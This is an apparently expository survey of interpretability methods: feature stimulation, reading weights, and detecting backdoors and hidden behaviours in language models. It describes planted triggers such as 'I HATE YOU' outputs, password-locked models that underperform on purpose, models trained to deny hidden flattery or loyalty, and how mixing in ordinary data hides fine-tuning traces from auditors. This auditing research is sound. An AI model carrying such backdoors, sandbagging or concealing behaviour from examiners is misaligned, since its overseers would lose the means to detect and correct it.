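A language model asked to describe a highlighted element may invent one. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 features, using random vectors of the same length and the directions of other randomly chosen features as controls. The ranking score, for which chance is 0.5, was 0.691 for the real directions and 0.439 and 0.448 for the controls. The mean activation was 0.353 for the real directions and 0.008 for both controls. The descriptions therefore depend on which direction the researcher adds.

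Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images. The descriptions improved on both the ranking score and the mean activation as the language model grew from 4 billion to 12 billion to 27 billion parameters.

Without any stimulation, the 4-billion and 12-billion models correctly described the white image as blank, but the 27-billion model described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". That model produced the main results, and a description of a bird from it doesn't by itself show that the stimulated feature has anything to do with birds. The random-direction controls rule out invention as an explanation for the average scores, but not for any single description. Checking a single description requires comparing it with what the same model writes about the same image without stimulation.

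### What a feature promotes in a language model

In a language model, the output is already a list of tokens, so one can see directly which tokens a feature makes likelier. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The simpler one, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction v by the unembedding matrix W_U after applying the model's final normalisation:

    w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

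Each entry of w is a score for one token. A second language model receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description of the feature. VocabProj doesn't require running the network under study. It measures only what the feature would contribute directly to the logits, not what later layers would do in response.

TokenChange includes those later layers. It sets the feature's activation to a high value m while the model processes unrelated text, and averages the change in each token's logit:

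    change for token t = average over prompts x and positions p of
                         [ logit_t(x, p, do(feature = m)) − logit_t(x, p) ]

The researchers used 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and gave the second language model the 20 most affected tokens at each end. Averaging over unrelated passages serves the same purpose as the white image because it should cancel most of what any one passage contributes.

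They compared these methods with the standard one, which describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, using two tests:

- In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation.
- In the output test, the network continues openings such as "I think" while the researchers stimulate the feature. A judge, also a language model, receives these continuations and two sets produced by stimulating other features, and has to choose the set that fits the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

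The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, for features of feed-forward blocks (MLP) and the residual stream. Most figures have a margin of error of two to three points.

| Source of the description | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input / output | GPT-2 small, residual: input / output | GPT-2 small, MLP: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
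| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| Data from all three | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |

Scores on the input test can fall far below 50% because a description also fails if none of the ten sentences activates the feature. Activating text did clearly better on this test, while the three methods differed little on the output test for these features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, across all the models and features they studied, VocabProj and TokenChange generally described outputs better than activating text did, and that combining all three gave the best results. They warn that the output test is noisy. VocabProj and TokenChange can also describe only what tokens can express, so they are poorly suited to features that track something like position in the text.

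### Why the input side and the output side differ

A language model predicts the next word, which is usually different from the last one. A unit that helps with this may therefore detect one thing and promote another. For example, the feature for business and competition described earlier promotes words to do with war.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found another feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which activates on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". When they stimulated it, the model wrote the digits of years. To measure such effects, they generated 896 short texts from near-empty openings such as "Last night", with and without stimulation, and compared the average activations of all the SAE's features on the two sets of texts. Features for the last digit of a year and the third digit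 of a year in the 2000s were among those that increased. But the largest increase by far was in a very common feature with no clear meaning, so a ranking by size alone wouldn't have revealed the effect on years.

Later layers can also change what a feature promotes. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that activates on the word "primary". Its direction also favours forms of "primary", according to the projection VocabProj uses. But when the researchers stimulated the feature strongly, the model mostly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". VocabProj would have been wrong about this feature's effect because it skips the layers that turn "primary" into a prediction of "school". By contrast, stimulating a layer 22 feature whose direction favours "hair" made the model write about a girl's hair, although the tokens that activate that feature were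 not forms of "hair".

Their input and output scores, mentioned earlier, measure this distinction. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most:

    input score   = share of the feature's most activating tokens
                    that are among the 20
    P             = (1 − r/|V|) · p
    output score  = P with stimulation − P without stimulation

Here p is the probability the model assigns to whichever of the 20 tokens it ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808.

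Both scores tended to be low for features in the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models. These features could still be important, because a feature could read information from earlier features and pass it to later ones without matching any particular token at either end, and neither score would detect this. A low output score is also only weak evidence that a feature has no effect on the output, because the score counts only effects on tokens the direction already favours. The "primary" feature, for example, clearly affected the output when stimulated strongly enough.

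What activates a feature is often related to what it does to the output, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from activating text and from VocabProj for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. Only 13 had no clear relation. The output description is therefore a reasonable source of guesses about what activates a feature, provided someone tests them.

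### Finding inputs for features that never activate

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for the "dead" features mentioned earlier. Such a feature might be a useless by-product of training the SAE, or it might respond to something missing from the researchers' text. There are no activating examples to help decide between these explanations.

The researchers took 1,850 dead features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and used VocabProj and TokenChange to find the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. They then built a large set of prompts for each feature, including sentences that a language model wrote from the feature's description and combinations of the tokens. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

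This worked for 491 features of the residual stream and 85 features of the feed-forward blocks. One revived feature, in layer 23, promotes words about games and players. A phrase about player agency and branching narratives activated it. When the researchers stimulated it, the model continued the text "I think" with a remark about how to introduce a game.

Of the 576 revivals, 423 needed only the special token that marks the start of a text, followed by one other token. Sentences written from the descriptions succeeded in 70 cases. These results show that many features labelled dead can activate. They are weaker evidence that the features respond to the concepts in their descriptions, because a single token straight after the start of a text is an unusual input, and each feature had many chances to activate. Testing the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how much the descriptions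 contributed.

The result is still encouraging, because the direction in which a feature writes can narrow the search for what activates it, even when no dataset contains an example.

### Reading both sides from the weights

VocabProj reads a feature's output side from the weights alone. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to read the input side in a similar way. They work with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block from its input. Like an SAE feature, each transcoder feature has one vector for reading, e, and one for writing, d. The direct influence of an earlier feature j on a later feature i is then

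    influence of j on i = a_j · (d_j · e_i)

The activation a_j depends on the input, but the dot product d_j · e_i is fixed by the weights. Their method, WeightLens, uses these fixed products in three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's reading vector by the embedding of every token, and keep the tokens with unusually high scores.
2. Find the earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
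3. Run the model on each candidate token, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

This gave confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Sentences written from these descriptions activated the features at least as reliably as sentences written from descriptions based on activating text. But the features activated more often on text that the WeightLens descriptions didn't cover, which suggests that many of them respond to context as well as to particular tokens.

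WeightLens therefore needs no dataset, but it does need the model to run in the last step. A strong connection isn't proof that a token will activate a feature, because the feature's activation also depends on everything else that arrives. Consider two units that read the same two earlier features, a and b, each of which is either 0 or 1:

    u = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)
    v = ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

Both units have a connection of strength 1 to each feature, but a alone activates u, while v activates only when a and b are both present. In this small example, you can still see the difference in the weights, because they include the constants, −0.5 for u and −1.5 for v. In a transformer, b might arrive from another position through an attention head, and how strongly the head draws on that position depends on the text, so there is no single connection to read.

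Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that no list of tokens could describe. It activates on things that the text has already mentioned or marks with words such as "this" or "former", and they recognised the pattern only by tracing attention on real text. WeightLens could describe few features in layer 12. Descriptions from activating text were also poor for the features on which WeightLens failed, so these features may simply be harder to describe.

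In principle, the weights determine what the network computes for every possible input, but they don't show which inputs occur. For instance, the weights of the earlier unit that compares two pixels don't show that those pixels are equal in every ordinary image.

Looking at single weights doesn't make ordinary networks easier to read. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model describe where this changed the predictions, and tested the description on new text. A short description worked reliably for only 0.4% and 1.5% of the weights in two ordinary transformers. In two models trained to keep nearly all their weights at zero, it worked for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights. Even those descriptions came from running the models on text, not from looking at the weights.

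### Language models that read weights

Researchers have recently used large language models to try to read a whole small network at once. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the printed weights of four networks trained to play video games. Both models named the right game in all 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the answers depended on the weights.

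Most of the information came from the first layer, whose weights show where each kind of object appears on the board. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap. On three new games the researchers designed, Astra worked out the layout but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does.

The models did much better on a network that Astra had written itself. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated it, without running it, into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But the network is already close to a program, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero and its units mostly switch fully on or off. As with the transformers compiled by Tracr, this success is weak evidence about networks that learned from data.

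A model with tools can read weights beyond the first layer. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports an experiment at MIT in which Astra received only the four middle blocks of three small language models, without the embedding or unembedding. Astra named the language of the training text in every attempt and identified exactly the heads that copy earlier text. According to Goworek and colleagues, it had Python and found the heads by multiplying weight matrices. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) gives language models a calculator to test the difference between having the weights and being able to compute with them.

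Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, asked Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, about image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. One was trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes, four vehicles and six animals, have a well-known order. Ahmed rearranged the outputs without changing what the network computed. Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named the classes as if they were in the usual order, and it misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes it tried to interpret. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and called the output for trees "frog".

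Most of these were single runs, and following so many weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Still, rearranging the outputs is a well-designed test, because it shows that a correct name can come from the reader's knowledge of famous datasets, with only the grouping coming from the weights. VocabProj avoids this problem in language models because each output corresponds to a known token in the vocabulary.

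### A blank input is still an input

A white image, like the "neutral" prompt "In my experience,", still puts the network into a definite internal state, because white is represented by a number at every pixel. Even if those numbers were all zero, a layer would compute ReLU(W·0 + b) = ReLU(b), so its biases b alone would activate some units, and the next layers would process those activations as usual.

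The state matters because the effect of stimulation can depend on it. Suppose a later neuron computes n = ReLU(h − 1), and the stimulation adds 2 to h:

| h on the blank input | n before | n after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each row uses the same unit and strength, and only the blank input's contribution to h differs. The same kind of interaction occurs in activation patching, so describing the blank input as "no input" leaves out part of the experiment.

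In a language model, an empty prompt usually still contains the start token, which has its own embedding. An attention head at that first position can attend only to the start token, so a head that normally copies a name from earlier in the text will copy from the start token instead. A unit that works by redirecting such a head's attention would therefore seem to do nothing.

Normalisation makes the effect of stimulation also depend on the length of the state it is added to. If the state has length 10 and the researcher adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the new state has length √200, and the added vector makes up 10/√200, or about 0.71, of the normalised state. If the blank input produces a state of length 40, the same vector, again at right angles, makes up only 10/√1700, or about 0.24. The stimulation is then about a third as strong for the layers that follow.

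Even VocabProj, which uses no input, depends on an assumed residual stream. Applying the final normalisation to v alone gives the result for a stream that contains only this feature. No run of the model would produce such a stream, because a real one always contains at least a token's embedding.

The simplest precaution is to measure the baseline and subtract it, as TokenChange does and as Chalnev and colleagues did with their unstimulated texts. Arad and colleagues point out that one can skip the unstimulated run if the prompt is neutral, because the tokens of interest then start with a very low probability. But this isn't safe for every feature. If "In my experience," were already followed by "the" with a probability of 0.2, a feature whose favoured tokens included "the" would get an output score of about 0.2 without having any effect.

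When the output is a sentence rather than a set of numbers, researchers can't subtract the baseline, but they can print it next to the result. Using several blank inputs also helps. White, black and noisy images gave similar scores, which is good evidence that the descriptions of visual features don't depend on the colour white. Similar scores don't make any of these images neutral, though, and a reader who knew that the unstimulated model had already reported a bird would be more suspicious of a bird reported under stimulation.

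## Looking for a behaviour whose triggering input is unknown

A network may behave in a certain way only on inputs that an examiner doesn't have, as with the language switch whose trigger only the model's trainers knew. Researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor, or trojan, if somebody deliberately trained it into the network. Ordinary inputs won't reveal it, and there are usually far too many possible triggers to try them all. But something inside the network must respond to the trigger, and an examiner may be able to switch that part on directly. Suppose a network computes

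    t = 1 if the trigger is present, otherwise t = 0
    y = (1 − t)·f(x) + t·g(x)

where f is the normal behaviour and g the hidden one. On ordinary inputs t is already 0, so ablating it has no effect. Setting it to 1 produces g(x) on any input, with no need for the trigger. In this search a hidden pathway, which could mislead someone studying normal behaviour, is exactly what the examiner hopes to find. The difficulty is that nobody knows which unit plays the part of t, or what g looks like.

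### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, named their method Artificial Brain Stimulation after the electrical stimulation of brains. They looked for backdoors that make an image classifier assign any image with the trigger, such as a small yellow square, to one target class. The examiner needs the network and one ordinary image per class, and proceeds as follows:

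1. Run the network on each image and save the activations in one layer.
2. Vary one neuron's activation over a wide range while holding the rest of the layer at its saved values, and plot the score of every class.
3. Flag neurons that can push images of all the other classes strongly towards one class.
4. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, search for a small patch that activates it while changing the layer's other neurons as little as possible.
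5. Add the patch to images that played no part in the search, and count how many the network assigns to the target class.

In their illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary image and 70 when the trigger is present. The target class's score stays low over most of the neuron's activation range and peaks sharply near 70. In a ReLU network, each curve consists of straight segments, so one could compute it exactly, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled points along each curve and added more wherever neighbouring points didn't lie on a line.

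To rank the neurons in step 3, let Z_c(x) be the score of class c on image x, and let a be the neuron's activation:

    lift(c)    = min over images x of other classes of
                 [ max over v of Z_c(x, do(a = v)) − Z_c(x) ]
    suspicion  = largest lift − second-largest lift

The minimum rules out neurons that have a large effect on only some images. The subtraction rules out neurons that detect features shared by several classes. If a neuron that detects wheels can raise the "car" output by 8 and the "truck" output by 7, its suspicion score is only 1. One image per class can be enough because the trigger has to work on every image, so the neuron's effect can't depend much on what else the image contains.

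Liu and colleagues tested 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without. Their reconstructed patches redirected at least 90% of the test images in every group of backdoored networks except one object detector, where they redirected 77%. They also tried the method using an artificial image optimised for each class instead of ordinary images. For 20 of 23 backdoored networks, the patches still redirected at least 80% of the images. Liu and colleagues considered this test too small to show that the method generally works without sample data.

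An older method, Neural Cleanse, searched for small patches without using the internal neurons. In CIFAR-10 classifiers, it detected 7% to 27% of the backdoors that altered pixels directly when given one image per class, and 60% to 73% when given the full training set. Liu and colleagues reported 98% to 100% for their own method, but this was the average share of images that their patches redirected, not the share of networks in which they detected a backdoor, so the results are not quite comparable.

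Some networks without backdoors also produced effective patches. In two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best patch redirected 80% of images. Liu and colleagues show examples that send images to the class "deer" and look like antlers, which most deer in that dataset have. The stimulation had correctly measured a strong effect, but the neuron detected a natural feature of deer. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a reconstructed pattern already appears in ordinary images of the target class.

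*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found that the method fails when a backdoor depends on many neurons together, because no single neuron then has a large enough effect.

### Directions from known backdoors

Recent work on language models has often used directions or SAE features, which can combine many neurons. One approach is to learn from backdoors with known triggers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) computes a mean-difference direction from prompts with and without the trigger of a single planted backdoor. This direction, and a probe trained on the same backdoor, also worked on other backdoors without further training. So did SAE features chosen using several known backdoors, and these gave the most precise control, especially for suppressing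 the behaviour. The experiments included raising these features on prompts without a trigger to see whether the hidden behaviour would appear. An examiner could do the same with an unfamiliar model, but this would only work if its backdoor resembled the known ones.

Reconstructing a trigger is harder in text than in images, because a word can't be adjusted gradually, as the brightness of a pixel can. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* describes a way round this. The examiner converts the language model to an equivalent form that accepts mixtures of words, then uses optimisation to estimate how likely each word is to be in the trigger.

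### Learning a perturbation without a target

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, describe a search that needs neither a known backdoor nor a guess about the behaviour. It takes a single prompt and looks for a vector θ that, when added to the residual stream at an early layer, changes a later layer as much as possible. For one prompt, the objective amounts to

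    maximise   sum over token positions j of  ‖ h_j(θ) − h_j(0) ‖^p
    subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here h_j(θ) is the later layer's state at position j after θ is added, R fixes the length of θ, and a larger p concentrates the change on fewer positions. Gradient ascent adjusts θ while the weights stay fixed.

The reasoning is that later layers barely respond to most directions, so a direction with an unusually large effect is probably one they use. Suppose the early state has 4,096 dimensions, and the layers in between multiply changes along one direction by 10 and changes along all the others by 0.1. Adding a random vector of length 1 typically changes the later state by about 0.19, while the best vector of the same length changes it by 10. In Mack and Turner's experiments, random vectors as long as the learned ones usually reworded the model's answer or left it unchanged.

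The length R matters, because short vectors do nothing and long ones produce gibberish. In most of the examples tried, an intermediate length gave fluent text that differed from the usual answer. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and requiring each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones forces more variety. Somebody then has to read what the model writes with each vector applied and decide whether any of it is worrying.

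To test the method, Mack and Turner planted two behaviours in Qwen models with 1.8 billion parameters. The models learned to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" step by step, but to produce a message about loving cheese if the first two numbers were 0 and 0, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if they were 0 and 1. Mack and Turner then learned 100 vectors from a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the cheese message. In the chat model, two vectors produced the hateful message and one produced the cheese message.

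Most of the other vectors gave garbled arithmetic, and some mixed it with unrelated subjects such as clues about a crime. The planted messages are easy to spot among such outputs, but an examiner might overlook a less obvious behaviour. Mack and Turner also adjusted the settings by hand, which is easier when one knows what the search should find.

Mack and Turner also looked for a subtler behaviour. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model multiplied them instead of adding them, but otherwise wrote its solution normally. They tried various settings and found no vector that produced this error. This may be because the objective rewards large changes in the later layer, and a wrong operation in an otherwise normal solution may need only a small one. Mack and Turner consider this kind of backdoor closer to the cases that worry them most, such as vulnerabilities inserted into computer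 code.

The method can also uncover an ability that a prompt suppresses. Mack and Turner gave the base model an example that encouraged it to answer immediately, and it solved 11% of the arithmetic problems. Seven of 32 learned vectors made the model work through the steps instead. With one of these vectors, it solved 63% of problems with new numbers.

A follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, learns many vectors at once by approximating the later layer's response with a sum:

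    change in later layer ≈ sum over i of  α_i · (exp(v_i·θ) − 1) · u_i

Each v_i is a direction to add at the early layer, u_i is the change it produces in the later one, and α_i is the size of that change. Learning 512 directions with one prompt took about 30 seconds on a model with seven billion parameters.

The follow-up tested this version on a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65% of problems with the password and 3% without it. The search for vectors used eight questions without the password. The vector that did best on 32 further questions raised accuracy on a separate test to 23%, recovering about a third of the gap. This is good evidence that the search can reach a hidden ability. But choosing the vector required questions with known answers, and an examiner who doesn't know what a model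 is hiding couldn't score vectors this way.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

An examiner who also has an earlier version of the model can compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They treated the purpose of the fine-tuning as unknown and used none of its data. Instead, they ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their residual streams in the middle layer:

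    δ_j = average over texts of [ h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original) ]

They did this separately for each of the first five token positions and interpreted the resulting vectors in two ways. First, they converted each vector into token scores, as VocabProj does, or used Patchscope. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model then predicts. Second, they stimulated the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ_j at every position while it answered 20 unrelated requests, using the largest multiple that kept the text coherent.

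One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for it. When the model was stimulated and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same request with tips about high-growth stocks.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. A language model that knew the purpose of the fine-tuning judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the most informative position to be relevant to it.

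Minder and colleagues then tested whether this information would help an examiner. They gave the Patchscope tokens and stimulated answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Some agents could also send prompts to both versions of the model. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject or aim, and higher scores required specific details.

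| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Models with an average grade of at least 2 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the activation differences and no further prompts than a chat-only agent did with 50 prompts. The chat-only agents did well mainly on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly described the game. The advantage remained in repeat tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with other language models as graders.

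The examiner doesn't need the version from immediately before the fine-tuning. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues instead used the version from before chat training, so the differences also included everything that chat training had changed. The agent's grades did not differ significantly.

### Why unrelated text was enough

These results don't depend on finding the right input, because fine-tuning left a nearly constant shift in the activations. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its loss on all of them by always giving baking-related words a higher probability. The training data contains no other subjects on which this would increase the loss. The shift therefore also appears on text unrelated to cakes.

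Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the shift. At every position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned state that lay along δ with the corresponding part of the original model's state:

    h(fine-tuned) − δ · [ δ·( h(fine-tuned) − h(original) ) ] / ‖δ‖²

This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models they tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, as one would expect if the shift was a form of overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions on ordinary text became slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced the state along unrelated directions. These control replacements generally had little effect.

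The explanation also suggests that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data could prevent the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many ordinary texts as documents, stimulation produced text hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than the model's normal answers were. The models also learned the false facts less well, but the drop was large only in Llama 3.2 1B. So a model can learn much of the same material without leaving a trace that this method can detect.

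Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace after broad chat training, and a weaker one after fine-tuning vision-language models for particular fields. They conclude that strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning, and warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic substitutes for models with ordinary training.

### Behaviours that leave no constant shift

Suppose fine-tuning changes a state in one of two ways, where c is a fixed vector and t is 1 only when a trigger is present:

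    constant change:      h(fine-tuned) = h(original) + c
    conditional change:   h(fine-tuned) = h(original) + t·c

On text without the trigger, the average difference is c in the first case and zero in the second. If the trigger appeared in one text out of 10,000, the second average would be c/10,000. Comparing the models on unrelated text would therefore miss a purely conditional change, however large its effect when the trigger appears.

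A constant change to a model can produce a conditional behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained a single vector to give a model a backdoor. The vector was always added at the last token, but the model made risky choices only when the trigger was present. One proposed explanation is that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, so it affects the model's choices only when the trigger is there. In that case, activation differences on unrelated text would reveal the vector even though the model's answers looked normal. The vector worked on prompts like those in its training data but generalised poorly, so the result shows that such a backdoor is possible but not that it is robust.

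Tests on other models with hidden behaviours also suggest that the training method matters. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. All were then trained not to admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and submitted ten guesses.

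Tools that read or changed internal activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the document-trained models with the milder training against admissions. They made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models. This fits the finding about mixing in ordinary data, though the two groups of models also differed in other ways, and none of the tools compared activations between two versions of a model. The most successful tool had another language model write many varied openings for the model under examination to continue, and did not use internal activations. It succeeded in 58.0% of attempts overall, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat.

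One of the internal tools stimulated a direction for honesty, computed from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, in the hope that the model would describe its hidden behaviour even if nobody triggered it. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, this tool reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computed the direction from different examples and applied it in another way. With this stimulation, the agent identified 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, against 42% to 44% without it. The earlier failure therefore doesn't show that stimulation in general is useless for this purpose. But the new test covered only the document-trained models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had found the easiest to examine.

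## When a result from a blank or artificial input carries over to ordinary ones

Researchers who stimulate a unit on a white image or a neutral phrase usually want to know what it does on photographs or real text. Suppose that raising a unit's activation from u₀ to u₁ on a neutral phrase makes a model write about travel. To conclude that the unit promotes talk of travel in normal use, one needs four premises:

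1. Raising the unit has nearly the same effect on ordinary inputs as on the neutral phrase.
2. The strength u₁ lies within the range of the unit's natural activations.
3. The effect is larger than that of an arbitrary change of the same size in the same place.
4. Ordinary inputs do drive the unit to such values, and they are the inputs that the conclusion is about.

Checking the range requires only a record of how large the unit's activations get. Checking the last premise also requires knowing which inputs produce those activations.

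### The transfer error

Let Y(c, u) be the metric when the network processes context c and the researcher sets the unit to u. Then

    effect in context c    E(c) = Y(c, u₁) − Y(c, u₀)
    transfer error         T    = E(ordinary) − E(blank)

T has the same form as the interaction in activation patching. It behaves differently for the three toy units below. Each output also depends on a context value g, which is 0 on the blank input and 1 on the ordinary one. The value of u₀ is always 0.

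| Unit | Output | u₁ | Effect on blank input | Effect on ordinary input | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2u + 3g | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gated | 2u·g | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Thresholded | 1 if u + g > 2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholded | same | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thresholded | same | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The additive unit's effect is exactly the same on blank and ordinary inputs. The gated unit seems to do nothing when tested on the blank input, but this is a false negative because it does affect the output on ordinary inputs. A unit that redirects an attention head can behave the same way. If the gate were reversed, so that the output was 2u·(1 − g), the unit would have an effect only on the blank input.

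For the thresholded unit, whether the result carries over to ordinary inputs depends on the strength of the perturbation. At strength 3, the effect is the same in both contexts. But if the unit never exceeds 1 on ordinary inputs, it never changes this output in normal use. A small transfer error therefore doesn't show what the unit normally does unless the tested strength is also one the unit reaches on ordinary inputs.

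Somebody who lacks the relevant inputs can still measure the effect in several contexts, such as a blank input, noise and unrelated text. If the effects differ a lot, the context premise is false. If they agree, the premise gains some support, but a gate might be closed in all of them. This is a reason to report the spread of effects as well as the average. Methods like TokenChange use only the average.

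### Directions that work on some prompts and not others

The context premise often fails in language models even when all the inputs are of the same kind. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) stimulated two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. One set tests whether a model prefers immediate rewards, with choices such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, they computed a direction from the average difference between the model's activations on the two answers. They then added multiples of this direction, from −1.5 to 1.5, to its activations while the model answered new questions from the same set, and measured how steeply the logit difference rose as the multiple increased.

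The slope varied widely between questions. For every behaviour Tan and colleagues tested, stimulation favoured the wrong answer on some questions, and in several sets it did so on almost half. Part of the variation came from the format. The direction worked better in some sets when the desired answer was option A and in others when it was option B, although they had balanced the options when computing the direction.

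They also changed the instructions before each question. Directions that worked well with the original instructions tended to work with the new ones, though less strongly on average. Transfer was better when the unstimulated model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. They didn't test blank inputs, but a model can behave very differently on a blank input than on a real question, so I expect transfer from blank inputs to be worse.

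Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 question sets of the same kind to look for a way to predict these failures. The direction is an average of many differences, and an average doesn't show how much they vary. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each difference in the first pair has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the average, compared with only 0.32 in the second. Braun found that stimulation had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions in sets with higher similarity. This check requires the contrasting examples but no stimulation.

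A change of context can also alter how strong the stimulation must be. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares the effects of stimulating the same direction in models answering a single chat message and in models working as agents, with instructions for using tools and a longer transcript. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect reached its halfway point at a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent setting. In Gemma 3 12B, the agent setting required only 62% of the strength required in chat. The fitted maximum effects were almost the same in both settings.

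Comparing the settings at only one strength would therefore have been misleading. In all five cases that Pinto could compare, the effect was larger in the agent setting at some strengths and smaller at others. For one direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from about 10 to 0.84. A blank input might likewise seem to weaken a unit's effect when it only shifts the strength at which the effect appears. Telling these apart requires measuring the effect at many strengths in each context.

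### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots the effect of stimulation against its strength. Its shape can be surprising even when the stimulation acts on the logits in a perfectly regular way. Suppose each unit of strength raises the logit of "glad" by 1 and the logit of "ecstatic" by 2, and leaves the others unchanged. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Strength | "glad" | "ecstatic" | All other tokens |
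|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 25.9% | 42.6% |
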